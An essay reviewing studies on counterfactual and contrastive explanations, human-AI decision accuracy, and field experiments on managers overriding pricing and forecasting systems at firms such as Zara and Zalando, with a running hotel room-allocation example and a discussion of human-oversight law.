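Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust*, tested whether counterfactuals help people spot errors. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth and judged how well the patients moved. Each participant judged eight cases with an AI that showed its three most important features, and eight with an AI that also showed counterfactuals. A counterfactual might show how much smaller a shoulder angle would have had to be for the AI to give a lower score. The researchers chose each set of eight so that the AI was wrong on five.

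With counterfactuals, participants made 29 fewer wrong decisions out of a total of 136 (21%). They took 75 seconds per case instead of 57. Their average trust in the system was 45 out of 100, compared with 74 without counterfactuals. Since the AI was right in only three cases out of eight, Lee and Chew interpret the lower trust as better judgement of the system.

The detailed counts allow another interpretation. The two groups changed in these ways when they saw counterfactuals:

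| Participants | More wrong answers rejected | More right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapists | 11 of 35 | 6 of 21 |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 | 4 of 30 |

The share of wrong answers that the therapists rejected rose by 31 percentage points, but so did the share of right answers they rejected, by 29 points. They may just have become more suspicious of every answer, which improves results when most answers are wrong. If they reacted the same way to a system that was right 90 times out of 100, they would reject about 3 more wrong answers and about 26 more right ones. The laypeople did become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they too would lose more than they gained with such a system.

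The AI made far fewer errors on the full set of videos than on the cases that Lee and Chew selected, so clinicians would see a higher share of correct answers than these participants did. The experiment also included only seven therapists, too few to measure the effect on experts precisely. The results justify testing counterfactuals further at a realistic error rate, but they are not yet enough to expect counterfactuals to reduce overreliance in a hospital.

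### Answering the mistake a person is likely to make

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) designed explanations to answer the question people would have asked. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed all the reasons for Pilates. A contrastive one began with the exercise many people would choose, resistance training, and followed with the reason Pilates was better, which is that it does more for flexibility.

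To find the likely human answer, the researchers fitted a second model to choices that other people had made without help. Both models scored how well each exercise matched the character's intensity, goals and preferences with a weighted sum. The first model's weights came from an expert's choices and the second's from laypeople's. The software compared the two exercises feature by feature using the expert's weights, and a language model turned the differences into sentences. The researchers made the AI choose the wrong exercise in two of the seven cases.

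The experiment kept 628 participants. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with one kind of support, then five more alone.

| Support | Right answers with support | Right answers alone afterwards | Wrong suggestions followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely answer | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 57% | 43% | 59% |

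People who had seen contrasts with a likely answer scored 0.35 standard deviations higher afterwards than people who had seen ordinary explanations, or on average 0.4 more right answers out of five. The researchers tested people straight after practice, so the gain might not last.

People shown contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise scored 41% afterwards. The difference between 41% and 47% was only marginally significant, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from anticipating the person's mistake. The comparison with the group that had no AI is also less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI but not from the group without it.

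The contrasts did not significantly affect overreliance or accuracy during practice. When the AI was wrong, people with AI support chose the right exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Buçinca and colleagues think this is partly because the alternative in the explanation was even worse than the AI's choice in those cases. A reviewer comparing two bad options may settle for the better one without considering a third.

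How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking gained more from the contrasts with a likely answer. They scored 52% afterwards, compared with 42% for the others.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

People tend to give too much weight to the first answer they see, a bias psychologists call anchoring. If the manager sees "37" before thinking about the night, their own estimate will probably stay close to 37. Some systems therefore have people enter their own answer before seeing the recommendation. In earlier experiments, this reduced overreliance, though people tended to dislike it.

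Buçinca and colleagues did not find that benefit. Participants who gave their own answer first still followed 59% of the AI's wrong suggestions. The researchers suggest that the explanation was too persuasive because it showed people exactly why their choice was worse than the AI's. These participants also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a contrast before deciding.

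Asking experts for their own view first can also make them too reluctant to accept the AI's advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who first reached their own view used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. Whether a hotel should ask its manager first therefore depends partly on which is worse, accepting a bad plan or rejecting a good one. Recording the manager's first answer is useful either way, because it lets the owner measure both mistakes later.

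*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong only when their trust in it was high. This reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Showing the reasons all the time helped less, and in one setting people did worse than with none. This may be because people stop reading a warning that appears every time.

### Evidence for and against each option

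A more radical remedy is to leave out the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the software helps to rule out unlikely options and the person chooses which of the others to examine. The software then gives the evidence for and against each chosen option, but doesn't necessarily recommend any of them.

Le and colleagues, including Miller, tested this with people who had to say whether a house's price was low, medium or high. They measured evidence with a formula:

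weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)],

where h is a possible answer and x is a feature of the house. Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are new, but only 20% of the others are. A new house then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "high". If the feature were less common among high-priced houses than among others, the weight would be negative and count against "high". Adding up the weights of all the features gives the total for each answer, provided that the features are independent.

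One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer. A third saw the evidence for and against all three answers, again without the AI's answer. Participants also stated how likely each answer was, which let the researchers penalise confident mistakes. Someone who was 80% sure of an answer got a penalty of 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong.

The third group made better decisions than the first and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. It also rejected slightly more of the AI's right answers than the first group did, but fewer than the second. Part of the fall in overreliance may come from hiding the AI's answer, since people couldn't copy it, but the second group's results suggest that hiding it is not enough by itself.

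*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reported less encouraging results. Participants saw evidence for or against an option only if they asked for it. They made little use of the evidence, and their decisions did not improve significantly. The results may differ because the evidence was already on the screen in the experiment by Le and colleagues. This explanation fits what Warren and colleagues found about documents.

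Under Miller's proposal, the hotel's software would show how a few plans perform on each measure, without marking 37 rooms as best. For a delivery plan or a hospital roster, the software would have to choose which of the many possible versions to show, and that choice would influence the reviewer.

### Being shown an answer and being able to ask

In almost all of these experiments, every participant in a group saw the same type of explanation. A reviewer who runs a what-if analysis chooses what to ask. This could help them test a specific suspicion, but they may also ask only questions likely to support it.

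Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested interactive tools in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*. In one task, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and could change a defendant's details to see how the AI's prediction changed. People found the AI more useful with these tools, but their decisions improved little, and the researchers warned that the tools might reinforce people's biases.

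Krarup and colleagues also let people put their own questions to a planner, but mainly measured satisfaction. Neither experiment compared people who were given a ready-made counterfactual with people who could ask for it, so it is still unknown whether asking is better than being shown an answer.

Optimisers are also rare in this research. The house-price, fact-checking, tutoring and stroke experiments all used software that predicts or classifies. The exercise study came closest, because its AI picked the highest-scoring option, but it had only seven options and no constraints. Experiments with planners and optimisers include those by Krarup et al., Zehtabi et al. and Sukkerd et al. Of these, only the experiment by Sukkerd et al., on robot routes, tested whether people could tell when a recommended plan was not the best one for their preferences.

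One likely reason is that it's hard to define a wrong answer for an optimiser. Researchers can compare an estimate of a house's price with its sale price, but a plan that is best by its own objective is wrong only if the objective, the constraints or the data are wrong. An experimenter therefore has to build in a fault and see whether people find it. For example, researchers could give managers a forecast that ignores a trade fair and measure how many notice with and without a what-if tool.

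Kenny and colleagues explored replacing human participants with language models as a cheaper way to compare explanations. They repeated five human experiments with 14 models and checked only whether the models put the explanations in the same order as people had. In the first experiment, on improving a medical prediction model, 12 of the 14 models tended towards the human order, but the agreement was clearly better than chance for only five. The researchers see this method as a supplement to tests with people, not a replacement.

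### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, each measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together did. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

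Results varied widely around the average. In decision tasks, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, while results were significantly better in tasks such as writing. Combining them tended to help when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to make results worse when the AI was better. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

Two later experiments fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues' participants were right in about 74% of cases with help, compared with 80% for the AI alone. The trained tutors did worse than the untrained participants, partly because they more often overrode the AI when it was right. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people with AI support got 56% right, while the AI alone got 71%. Lee and Chew's participants are an exception. They judged patients better than the study's unusually poor AI did, but seeing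 its answers generally made their judgements worse.

These results are a reason not to have a person review every decision when that person has no information the system lacks. Participants in the exercise study read the same description of Natalie that the AI used, so they could improve on its answer only by reasoning better. But a hotel manager who has heard about a trade fair that is missing from the forecast could improve the plan even if they are worse than the system at calculating it.

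## What human overrides add and what they cost

A reviewer overrides the system by replacing its recommendation with another decision. The hotel's manager does this by holding back 45 rooms instead of the recommended 37, because the forecast leaves out a trade fair. Most companies that use such systems allow overrides, and several have measured what they earn or cost the company.

### Three arguments for human judgement

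One argument for letting managers override the system is that they may know things its data lack. A company can test this argument by checking whether overrides turn out better than the system's recommendations would have, especially when the manager had information the system lacked. If overrides do no better even in those cases, the argument fails for that company, however experienced its managers are.

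People can also weigh values that the objective omits. After the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, Air New Zealand's pricing system raised regional fares from their usual US$89–102 to about US$534 (Mohammed and Denizci Guillet, 2025, *Application of heuristics to revenue management systems override decision-making*). An employee who capped those fares might have reduced the airline's revenue, so it is better to judge such an override by whether managers state their aim beforehand, act the same way in similar cases, and achieve the aim than by revenue. For example, if the hotel's manager sells extra discounted rooms to keep goodwill, guests who get those rooms should return more often than guests the hotel turns away.

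Finally, someone must answer for the decision. Whether they can is judged by whether they had the time, information and authority to change it, and whether anyone corrects mistakes afterwards. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, category managers propose discounts and pricing managers approve them in batches that can contain thousands of products. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* that the pricing managers check only whether the overall discount level suits the country. They can therefore answer for that level, but hardly for the price of an individual product.

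### The result that nobody sees

At one long-established airline, the revenue management system controls ticket offers for more than 6,000 flight departures a day. Analysts can intervene at almost every stage. They set fares, mark trade fairs and school holidays in the forecast, change the lowest fare at which the system will sell a seat, and close cheap booking classes. They can also exclude sales data from days with strikes or bad weather so those days don't distort later forecasts.

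The airline's forecasting analysts told researchers they find it hard to judge whether a forecast is right or how the system will react to a change. They can also hardly check the results, because they don't know what would have happened without the change. The researchers interviewed only four analysts, though one researcher also spent three months doing the job. The study describes the difficulty well but does not measure how often the analysts were right.

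Dividing the work can cause further errors. One group of analysts at the airline used to adjust forecasts, while another adjusted the system's later calculations without access to the detailed forecasts. Suppose one analyst at the hotel adds eight guests to the forecast for the trade fair, so the system holds back 45 rooms. A colleague who doesn't know this then adds eight more rooms for the same fair. Holding back 53 rooms earns €222 less than holding back 45, almost as large a loss as the €243 from ignoring the fair. The airline later reorganised the jobs so that both groups could see the forecasts and the later calculations.

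Let Y(1) be a night's revenue with an override and Y(0) its revenue without one. The effect of the override is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two happens. Comparing nights with and without overrides doesn't solve the problem, because the manager chooses which nights to change. If most overrides happen during trade fairs, those nights may earn more than others even if the overrides reduce revenue.

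Sometimes the hotel can work out the missing figure. Suppose the manager holds back 45 rooms and 43 full-price guests come. The hotel takes €15,200 and would have taken €14,960 with 37 rooms held back, so the override gains €240. If only 39 full-price guests come, the override loses €560. The hotel can calculate this because it saw everyone who wanted a full-price room, and because holding back rooms doesn't change how many people want one. If the manager holds back 30 rooms and sells them all, the hotel can't tell how many more it could have sold unless it records refused requests. Overriding a price changes demand, so even a complete record of requests isn't enough.

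A company can instead let chance decide which overrides take effect. In a randomly held-out share of cases, the system's recommendation stands even if the manager wants to change it. The difference in average results between these cases and the others estimates the effect of overrides. The hotel would need roughly 250 override nights in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of €240, because its revenue has a standard deviation of about €960 a night. With 20 trade-fair nights a year, that would take 25 years. A large retailer can collect enough cases in two weeks.

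### Zara's clearance sales

Until 2007, Zara's country managers set clearance prices from experience. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes how they estimated when the remaining stock would run out and usually cut the price if that date fell after the end of the sale. Their aim was to sell nearly everything, which doesn't always earn the most. If a shop can sell 60 shirts at €20 or all 100 at €10, the higher price brings in €1,200 and the lower one €1,000.

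Caro and Gallien helped Zara build its revenue-maximising system. It increased clearance revenue by about 6% in a controlled trial in all Belgian and Irish stores in 2008. Zara then introduced it in other countries, but left the final decision to the country managers. Their pay rose with revenue, so the company expected them to follow the system's recommendations.

In the winter sales of 2010, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the system's price recommendations, and franchise managers followed 46.4%, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report. Managers often cut prices that the system recommended leaving alone. The median recommended cut was zero, while managers' median cut was almost 20%.

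The overrides followed the old rule, with managers about one percentage point more likely to override for each extra week that the stock was likely to last. Each additional price to set made managers of Zara's own stores 2.6 points more likely to override. It made franchise managers 1.5 points less likely to do so, perhaps because they left the harder problems to the software.

To draw the managers' attention to revenue, Zara began showing them the measure that the system maximised in 2011, which was clearance revenue divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices. This had no significant effect on franchise managers' adherence. In 2012 Zara added each manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier. Franchise adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points from its baseline of 46.4%, after allowing for changes in Zara's own stores. Managers probably found the revenue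 figure hard to interpret until they had something to compare it with.

The franchise managers who had followed the system least increased their adherence by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Some of this may be chance, since people with unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the average. Zara also made each change everywhere at once, so the researchers had to use its own stores for comparison, where managers had helped to design the changes. The researchers call these results preliminary.

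None of this shows how much a typical override cost. The 2008 trial compared the new pricing process with the old one, which is good evidence that the system beat the managers' rule on average. But a manager who departs from the system in a few well-chosen cases might still improve on it. Revenue rose along with adherence between 2010 and 2013, but other things could have changed too. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think that managers only occasionally know something the system doesn't, but they could not examine those cases separately with their data.

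### Blocking overrides at random

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report a more direct test of overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool flagged parts that stores should stop stocking, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer randomly chose around 15% of the stores to follow the tool and applied the merchants' decisions in the rest.

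The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profits for parts in the growth stage, when sales are still increasing, and lowered them for mature and declining parts. One likely reason is that a new part has a short sales history, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits are reaching the age at which they need repairs. For an older part, the sales history probably already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

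The difference between growth-stage parts and the rest is more certain than the overall loss. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other assumptions, such as a different cost of holding stock, the difference between stages remained clear, but the overall loss was in most cases significant only at the 10% level.

Zalando ran the largest experiments. Its algorithm sets most prices, but category managers can replace them with larger discounts. During the study, these overrides made up about 7% of daily prices and about 15% of revenue. Huelden and colleagues, most of whom worked at Zalando, used the company's software to predict the profit margin under the manager's price and under the algorithm's. They took the half of the overrides that looked worst by this measure, covering about 33,000 products, and blocked a random share for 15 days. The managers who proposed these discounts did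 not know about the experiment. A larger trial then covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality.

| Effect of blocking overrides | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller trial, worst-looking half only | −65.2% | −60.3% | +236.5% |
| Larger trial, all overrides | −39.4% | −38.1% | −12.7% |
| Larger trial, worst-looking half | −26.9% | −20.9% | +10.5% |
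| Larger trial, best-looking half | −49.6% | −51.2% | −32.1% |

In the larger trial, blocking all overrides or only the worst-looking half had no statistically significant effect on profit. Blocking the best-looking half clearly reduced profit, so the managers who made those overrides were adding something the algorithm lacked.

The 236.5% gain may be misleading. Profit on those products was probably close to zero under the managers' prices, which makes even a small change look large as a percentage. The larger trial found a much smaller gain for the same kind of override. Two weeks is also a short time to measure profit in fashion, because clothes that don't sell at a higher price may need steeper discounts later.

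Whether the managers' overrides helped depends on whether the measure is revenue or profit. Blocking overrides reduced revenue in every row of the table, so even the worst-looking half of them helped revenue. Only the best-looking half clearly helped profit.

Some of the weak overrides may occur because category managers set a single discount for a product across all countries, as setting each one separately would take too long. The algorithm can choose a different discount for each country. A manager may be right that a coat needs a discount in Spain, but the same discount can lose money in Finland. Letting managers choose which countries an override applies to could keep the discount where it helps.

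Huelden and colleagues suggest using the predicted margins to block poor overrides and let good ones through. The results support this on average. But the predicted margins come from the company's own forecasts, so using them this way could also block an override by a manager who believes the forecast is wrong.

### When knowing something is enough

A manager can be a worse forecaster than the system and still improve its forecast. Suppose the system's forecasts of full-price demand have a typical error of a = 4 guests and the manager's have a typical error of b = 8, with neither too high nor too low on average. If c is the covariance of the two errors, meaning how far they move together, the best weight to put on the manager's forecast is

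w = (a² − c) / (a² + b² − 2c).

If the errors are unrelated, c is zero and w is 0.2. Combining the forecasts then reduces the typical error from 4 guests to about 3.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, c is 16 and w is zero, so the manager's forecast adds nothing. If the correlation is 0.8, giving the manager's forecast a weight of 0.2 raises the typical error to about 4.6. A correlation that high could arise if the manager relies on the same booking reports as the system. The value of the manager's forecast therefore depends on how much the manager knows that the system doesn't, as well as on how accurate the manager is.

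In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this situation from the perspective of a person who has private information and receives advice from an AI. In their model, the benefit of the advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. They also consider correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping information as independent. A manager makes this mistake by reading the booking report and then counting the system's agreement as a second piece of evidence.

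People may also fail to recognise when they know something the algorithm doesn't. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight every time. The hotel example shows the harm this can do. Suppose a trade fair takes place on one night in ten and raises mean demand from 40 to 50, and the manager knows about it but the system doesn't. On other nights, the system correctly forecasts 40, while the manager guesses 30 or 50 equally often.

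| What the manager does | Loss on a fair night | Average loss on other nights | Average loss per night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always accepts the system's plan | €358 | €0 | €36 |
| Always goes halfway to own forecast | €107 | €94 | €95 |
| Always uses own forecast | €0 | €355 | €319 |
| Overrides only for fairs | €0 | €0 | €0 |

Going halfway costs more than twice as much here as never overriding. It would cost less only if fairs took place on more than about 27% of nights.

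In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) suggest asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have, instead of asking for their own forecast. They prove in simplified models that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. The hotel's manager would answer "ten more guests" on the night of a fair and "none" on an ordinary night, and guesses about ordinary demand would no longer affect the plan.

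This works only if managers can tell what they know from what they only suspect. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found in an experiment on fact-checking that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The best policy used the AI's decision where its confidence was high and gave uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. The policy suits errors that are reflected in the AI's confidence. The hotel's system has no data on the trade fair, so its confidence would be just as high for that night as for any other.

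In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) modelled the past pricing of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer and showed that person the model's price in real time. Profit on those quotes was 11% higher than in a control group. The model had none of the salespeople's private information, so the gain came mainly from applying their own pricing more consistently. The researchers also estimated that salespeople earn more than the model on unusual or complex quotes, and proposed leaving those quotes to the salespeople.

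### Other field evidence on forecasts

Studies of retail forecasts disagree about when people help. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023), a field experiment with about 1,888 products, found that human changes helped most when forecasts looked far ahead and uncertainty was low, and least when horizons were short and uncertainty was high. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on another large retailer's records, reports that selective overrides improved forecasts when past data were limited or uncertainty was high.

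The disagreement may come from two meanings of "uncertainty". If sales vary at random, a person can't predict the variation any better than a model can. But past data are a poor guide when conditions are new, and a person may know what has changed. A hotel manager should therefore be more useful when a competitor opens across the road than when demand is just erratic.

Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Managers consistently lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, though the label "AI" changed how they interpreted the system's performance. The direction of these corrections is encouraging, but a correction in the right direction can still be too large.

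Overrides also affect what the system learns. *Human in the Loop Dynamic Pricing*, from the consultancy Charles River Associates, summarises an analysis in which early interventions were valuable because they improved the data for later recommendations. Overrides can also make the data worse. A hotel manager who keeps holding only 30 rooms for full-price guests will never record more than 30 of them. Unless the forecast allows for the guests the hotel turned away, the system may eventually recommend 30 itself, and the manager will seem to have been right.

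### Confidence, targets and pressure

Mohammed and Denizci Guillet interviewed 20 revenue management professionals about why they override hotel systems. Eleven mostly relied on anchoring, adjusting the system towards a reference value such as last year's result or a target. The other nine mostly showed what the researchers call overconfidence, trusting their own knowledge of the market over the system. These nine often explained that they couldn't see how the system reached its recommendations.

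The researchers then surveyed 172 professionals who used such systems and overrode them. A one-standard-deviation increase in anchoring was associated with hotel performance 0.205 standard deviations higher, while the same increase in overconfidence was associated with performance 0.154 standard deviations lower. The survey measured performance mostly by asking respondents to rate their hotel against its competitors, although the room rates and occupancy they reported gave similar results.

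These figures don't show that anchoring helps. A manager whose hotel did well last year has good reason to use last year as a guide, so good performance may lead to anchoring. The survey also didn't compare anyone's overrides with the system's recommendations. Some of the people it classed as overconfident may really have known their market better.

According to the interviews, some companies encourage managers to change only the system's inputs, and one interviewee had a target that limited the number of overrides. Managers said that changing inputs complied with policy and left evidence that could justify their decisions. This is reasonable if the manager expects a trade fair to bring eight more guests. But a manager who wants to sell 70 discounted rooms for goodwill could get the same result by lowering the mean forecast from 40 to 33. The records would then show a forecast that nobody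 believed, and the owner would never learn that the hotel was paying for goodwill.

Managers may also use their discretion for reasons unrelated to local knowledge. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let store managers set prices. The managers began doing so after two months and tended to raise prices. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that managers under pressure from independent store owners tend to give in, which makes the forecasts worse. The owners seem more careful with cash and regard the model as a sales ploy.

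### Overrides that lose money for a reason

The accuracy figures in these studies can't show whether a manager who lets a store owner order less stock is being weak or treating the owner fairly. Judged by forecast accuracy, the manager has made a mistake. But if the owner has to pay for goods that don't sell, caution may be a legitimate aim.

The other field studies have the same limit, because they score overrides mainly by revenue, profit or adherence. A car-parts merchant might keep a slow-selling part so that someone whose car has broken down can get it the same day. The experiment would measure the lost profit but not the customer's saved time. At Zara, an early price cut might free space for the new collection, but clearance revenue alone could not show this benefit because it excludes the new collection's sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the managers' choices to habit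 instead.

Costly overrides may not usually serve a good purpose. To find out more, a company can ask managers to record the aim of an override before they see its result, and then measure whether the override achieved that aim. Suppose the hotel's manager records "goodwill" as the reason for selling 70 discounted rooms instead of 63. If the hotel offers the extra rooms on randomly chosen nights, it can compare later bookings by everyone who asked for a discounted room on those nights with later bookings by those who asked on other nights.

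## What a reviewer needs and what the law requires

The hotel's owner can ask the manager to record a reason for every override. The records will be of little use if the manager has no time to think about each night, or expects trouble for overriding the system. Laws that require human review have a similar weakness, because an organisation can assign a reviewer without giving them a real chance to change the result.

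### Conditions for effective review

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that to do this, a reviewer must be able to change the decision or its effects, know enough to pick the right action, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. For example, a hotel manager can prevent a loss from a wrong forecast only if they hear about the trade fair and can change the plan.

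On this account, people are morally responsible for preventing a harm if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. A clerk who had no way to notice an error is therefore not responsible for it, and the employer who designed the job can't fairly blame the clerk.

A reviewer needs to see the inputs as well as the recommendation, and to know what an intervention would do. Sterz and colleagues include what-if analysis among the design features that help with this. But what-if analysis takes time. A reviewer who has to check 400 loan refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Lee and Chew's participants took 75 seconds to judge one patient's movement using counterfactuals.

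Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they see it as making the other conditions easier to meet. Training can help, particularly if it exposes people to the system's errors before they encounter them in real work. For an optimised decision system, this would mean practising on plans based on a wrong forecast or missing a constraint.

A reviewer's power to intervene has to be real. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or raising an objection that the organisation always ignores.

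Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after an override may accept a recommendation they doubt because they can't think of a good explanation for rejecting it. Conflicting duties can have the same effect, as in their example of a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates to interviews and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the ranking alone. A hotel manager whose bonus depends on revenue has a similar conflict when protecting guests from a system that maximises revenue.

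People struggle to stay attentive when a system is usually right, and they tend to stop looking for errors after a long time without seeing one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests making oversight work more motivating and satisfying, but accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing it badly.

Sterz and colleagues' definition leaves open how much of each condition is enough, so a company can't use it to work out whether 72 seconds will do. It can find out by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

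### Overrides in RealPage's rent software

RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, who are formally free to reject its recommendations. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company under antitrust law. According to their complaint, a property manager could accept a recommendation with little effort, or let the software accept it automatically, but had to give a business reason for charging a different rent. They also alleged that one of RealPage's pricing advisers could then dispute the reason and take the disagreement to the manager's superior.

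RealPage denied breaking the law and said its customers were free to reject any recommendation. Each side had a motive for its description, because the claim that the software helped landlords coordinate rents is weaker if they could, and often did, reject its advice. In November 2025 the company and the Department proposed a settlement, mainly about the use of competitors' private data, so no trial tested the government's account of the overrides.

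It is sensible to ask managers why they overrode a recommendation, and an owner who wants to learn from overrides has to do so. The problem with the alleged arrangement is that managers could accept a recommendation without giving a reason, while an employee of the company that made the recommendation judged their reasons for rejecting it. To check whether reviewers have real authority, an investigator can compare the time and number of people needed to accept a recommendation with those needed to override one, then look at what happened to the reviewers who overrode most often.

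### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that most rules on human oversight demand something people can't do. Green surveyed 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance, and material on risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement. Others require "meaningful" review, as Washington State does when its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions.

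Green cites experiments on how people work with algorithms, most of which suggest that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. A rule that relies on human oversight therefore gives little protection. But it allows an agency that could not let an algorithm decide alone to adopt one if an official signs off on each decision. The sign-off reassures the public and lets the vendor and the agency blame the official when something goes wrong. Green concludes that such rules can make it easier to use a faulty system than it would be if nobody had promised any oversight.

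Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. A human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or does not suit the decision.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, that operators have sometimes caught a system's errors, and that researchers are learning which designs help them. They warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has said clearly what makes it effective. Green also wants evidence about the particular form of review, so the two positions are closer than they look. An agency could offer results like those of Zalando's best-looking overrides, which clearly raised profit. The experiments in which people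 and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone are a reason to ask for such evidence.

Another reply is that approval in advance can't replace review during use. An agency that approves a forecasting system in January does not know that a competitor will open in June. Somebody has to notice the new competitor, probably a person who works with the recommendations.

Green's argument is hardest to answer when the system's objective is at fault. A reviewer who checked Trivago's hotel rankings one search at a time might have corrected some of them, but the ranking formula would still have favoured booking sites that paid more per click. Case-by-case review fixes such a fault only if the corrections lead somebody to change the formula.

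### A review step built on "what if" questions

A review step for the hotel could combine these points with the evidence on explanations and overrides. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, though parts of it have some support.

Oversight begins with choosing which cases to review, since nobody can examine all of them properly. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has a single answer, the software decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set, which made the final decisions more accurate on certain tasks. The guaranteed probability assumes that new cases resemble old ones, but cases on the night of a trade fair may not.

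How close a decision was is not a good guide either. Choosing between 37 and 38 rooms is close, but the wrong choice costs the hotel only about €4 a night. In the lending example, an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying just misses the 80% threshold. Approving that loan would cost the lender £50 on average, while a refusal might cost the applicant a home. The cases worth a person's time are more likely to be those where:

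- an input, or a combination of inputs, lies outside past data;
- a plausible error in an input would change the plan at a substantial cost;
- the decision has serious consequences for somebody;
- a member of staff or a customer reports something the system doesn't know.

A person should also review a random sample of the remaining cases, because otherwise nobody will find out what the selection misses. If 2% of the unselected decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one.

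Before approving a plan, the reviewer answers a few questions. For a night when the manager has heard about a trade fair, they might look like this:

| Question | How to answer it | Answer for the hotel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the forecast based on? | Show the inputs and past bookings | A mean of 40, with no entry for the fair |
| What would make the system hold back 45 rooms? | Counterfactual explanation | A mean forecast of about 47.5 |
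| Why not hold back 45 rooms anyway? | Contrastive question | It costs €222 if the forecast is right |
| What if the fair brings eight more guests? | What-if analysis | Holding back 45 rooms instead of 37 gains €243 |
| Who loses something that the objective leaves out? | The reviewer's own knowledge | Eight more discount customers have to go elsewhere |

The manager still has to judge whether the rumour is true. This can't be calculated, so the screen should show it as a separate question so that the manager doesn't have to think of it unprompted.

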